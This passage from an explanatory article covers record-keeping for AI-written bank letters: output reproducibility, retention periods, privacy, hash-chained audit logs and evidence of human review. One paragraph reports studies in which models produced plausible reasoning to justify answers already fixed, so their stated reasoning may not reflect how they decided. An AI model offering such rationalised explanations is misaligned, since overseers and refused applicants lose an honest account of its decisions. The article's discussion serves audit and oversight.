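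| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31.3% |

Four of the five models wrote the same database query every time, even with some randomness. GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent outputs on every task, including the client summaries. Answers about documents varied most, and three of the five models did not repeat them reliably even at temperature 0.

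The paper's abstract gives 25–75% as the share of answers to document questions that drifted, but the body gives the same range as the share that stayed the same. In the table, the share that stayed the same at temperature 0.2 ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%, so neither version is quite right.

The figures are imprecise because each comes from only 16 runs. GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% is 2 runs out of 16, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Qwen's 56.3% rose to 93.8% when the server handled four requests at once, then fell back to 56.3% with sixteen. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models are more consistent, but they tested only one model of the largest size, which differs from the others in more than size. All five models are also old now.

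The test is also strict. It counts one changed comma as drift, so a low score doesn't mean that the answers contradicted each other. A looser measure for facts compares the citations and numbers, but it lets numbers differ by 5%, which is $736 on a payoff of $14,723. A letter that omitted the $75 fee would therefore count as unchanged.

Even with no randomness, a model can give different answers to the same request. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes how the server splits up the arithmetic, and so how it rounds. Usually this makes no difference, but when two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different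 answers to 1,000 identical requests.

A bank may also be unable to reproduce an earlier output because the supplier has withdrawn the model or fixed a bug in it. The search software may also rank two equally good passages in a different order, which changes what the model reads. Khatchadourian and Franco address the search problem by ranking passages under fixed tie-breaking rules and logging which version of the document library the model used.

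The paper also recommends models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks, and its tables label the largest model "Non-compliant". That goes too far, because none of the rules described above requires a firm to regenerate a letter word for word. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep a copy of the letter it sent, which it can do with any model. The paper also ties its controls to SR 11-7, which the regulators withdrew about five months later. It accepts that a repeatable answer can be wrong, and a bank that chose a weaker model for its consistency might well send more wrong letters.

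Firms have to store the text their models produce, because they may never be able to generate it again. Storing it is far easier than regenerating it. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, 10,000 records a day come to 500 megabytes, or about 183 gigabytes a year. Seven years of records would fit on a single hard drive, though a bank will want several copies.

Given the stored ledger figures, version 2.1 of the payoff rule will return $14,723.00 today and in ten years. An auditor can therefore rerun the rule, but can only read what the checker model or the human reviewer decided. This is an advantage of fixed rules regardless of how many errors they catch.

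### How long to keep it and who can read it

Retention periods vary widely.

| Record | How long | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit applications and refusals | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant | Regulation B |
| US brokers' business communications | 3 years | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | At least 6 months | AI Act |
| EU investment firms' records of client orders and related conversations | 5 years, or 7 if the regulator asks | MiFID II |

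A car-loan letter in the US doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. In practice, how long to keep its records depends on how long the customer has to sue over the letter, which varies by state. Six months would be too short for almost any loan letter, because a customer might not discover a wrong fee until she pays off the loan.

Keeping every record forever is also risky, because EU data protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and logs of customer messages contain a lot of personal data. For example, customers explain late payments by writing about illness, divorce and lost jobs. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework treats prompts, outputs and logs as new data that a bank may need to govern, and lists minimisation, deletion and suppliers' use of data among the privacy questions. The model's supplier may hold its own copy of every message,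 so the bank's contract has to cover deleting those copies too.

The bank can limit the harm by giving people only the access they need. Engineers looking for a retrieval fault can usually work with masked names and account numbers. Staff handling a complaint need only the complaining customer's records. Nobody who writes prompts or approves letters should be able to change the log, and the system should record who reads it.

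Reviewers have a privacy interest as well, because a log of what each person opened, and when, is a detailed record of their working day. The bank should tell staff what it collects. If managers use the log to rank people by speed, reviewers will learn to open every document briefly without reading it properly.

### Chained hashes

After a complaint, someone may be tempted to alter the record, perhaps by changing "call note not opened" to "opened". The bank can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. With SHA-256, which Khatchadourian and Franco apply to each output, changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

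In a chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of record *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins the pieces on either side of it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,117 | Draft blocked, fee missing | 9c1e | 52ab |
| 4,118 | Car-loan reply, edited and sent | 52ab | e07d |
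| 4,119 | Late-fee reply, sent | e07d | 1f64 |

If someone alters record 4,118, its hash will no longer be e07d. Record 4,119 still contains e07d, so a program that recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

An insider who can write to the whole log can defeat the hash chain by altering a record and recalculating every later hash, which takes minutes for a year of records. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the insider can't influence, such as the external auditor. If the bank sends it every evening, the insider can change that day's records without leaving a trace only until then. Sending it every hour shortens this window to at most an hour.

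Even then, the hashes only show that a record has changed. They can't restore the original, so the bank also needs a protected second copy. A broker that relied on hashes alone would not meet SEC Rule 17a-4.

A chain also can't reveal a reply that never entered the log. To detect missing records, the bank can compare the number of replies sent with the number logged. If the mail system sent 10,000 replies on Monday and the log has 9,998, two replies went out without a record, and somebody should find out how.

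Removing a record breaks the chain, so the usual approach is to chain only the fingerprints and keep the text elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the text and leaves the fingerprint. If the text is short or predictable, someone could still recover it by hashing likely guesses ("payoff $14,723.00") until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank deletes the number along with the text.

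### Complete logs that prove little

A perfect chain guarantees that the log still contains what the software wrote. It doesn't make what the software wrote worth reading.

The OCC prepared its framework with the help of AI and says in a footnote that "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." That is fine for a footnote. But if it were the loan bank's whole record of a review, it would not show whether the reviewer spent an hour with the contract or only fixed a comma before approving.

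Recording what the reviewer opened, and for how long, is better, but it is more reliable for showing that she didn't read a letter than that she did. If she approved forty letters at four seconds each, the log shows that she didn't read them. If she had a letter open for three minutes, she might have been reading it or away from her desk. The contract line she selected as her reason is somewhat stronger evidence that she read it.

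A model's explanation of its own answer can be unreliable evidence of how it produced that answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm might store this text as the reason for the decision. Open Banker reports that leading researchers consider such reasoning useful for monitoring but warn that it may not reflect what the model computed. In some studies, models produced plausible reasoning to fit an answer that was already fixed.

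Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The bank can test this explanation by raising the income in the file and running the model again. It needs several runs of each version because outputs vary between runs. If the model refuses in 16 of 16 runs with the real income and in 15 of 16 with a much higher one, income probably didn't decide the case. The test isn't conclusive, since two problems in the file might each justify a refusal alone. But if the explanation fails the test, the bank shouldn't use it in the letter telling the applicant why she was refused.

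Version numbers can also be misleading. If someone corrects a typo in rubric version 5 without changing the number, the log will show verdicts made under two different texts as version 5. Storing a hash of the rubric's text beside its version number makes the change detectable.

Some faults are visible in the log but go unnoticed because nobody checks it. A "decorative check", which records a failure but lets the letter go out anyway, shows up as a failed critical check with a sending time and no human decision. The bank can search for that pattern every night. It can also pick twenty sent letters a month and ask someone who didn't build the system to explain, from the log alone, why each one went out. The letters that person can't explain show which fields are missing from the log.

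Each of these records covers a single letter, so it can't establish how well a check works. Record 4,118 shows that the checker flagged one bad phrase, but not how many it misses. The bank should therefore store the test results with each version. For rubric version 5, that means keeping the 200 wrong drafts from the final test and recording which 180 the checker caught. The bank should also store the weekly samples, including the letters and the name of whoever checked them, because nobody can recheck a result recorded only as "0 errors in 300".

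The same goes for the reviewer. A record that she caught 40 of the 50 planted errors in the weeks around 22 June is much better evidence of how carefully she was reading than her click at 11:50.
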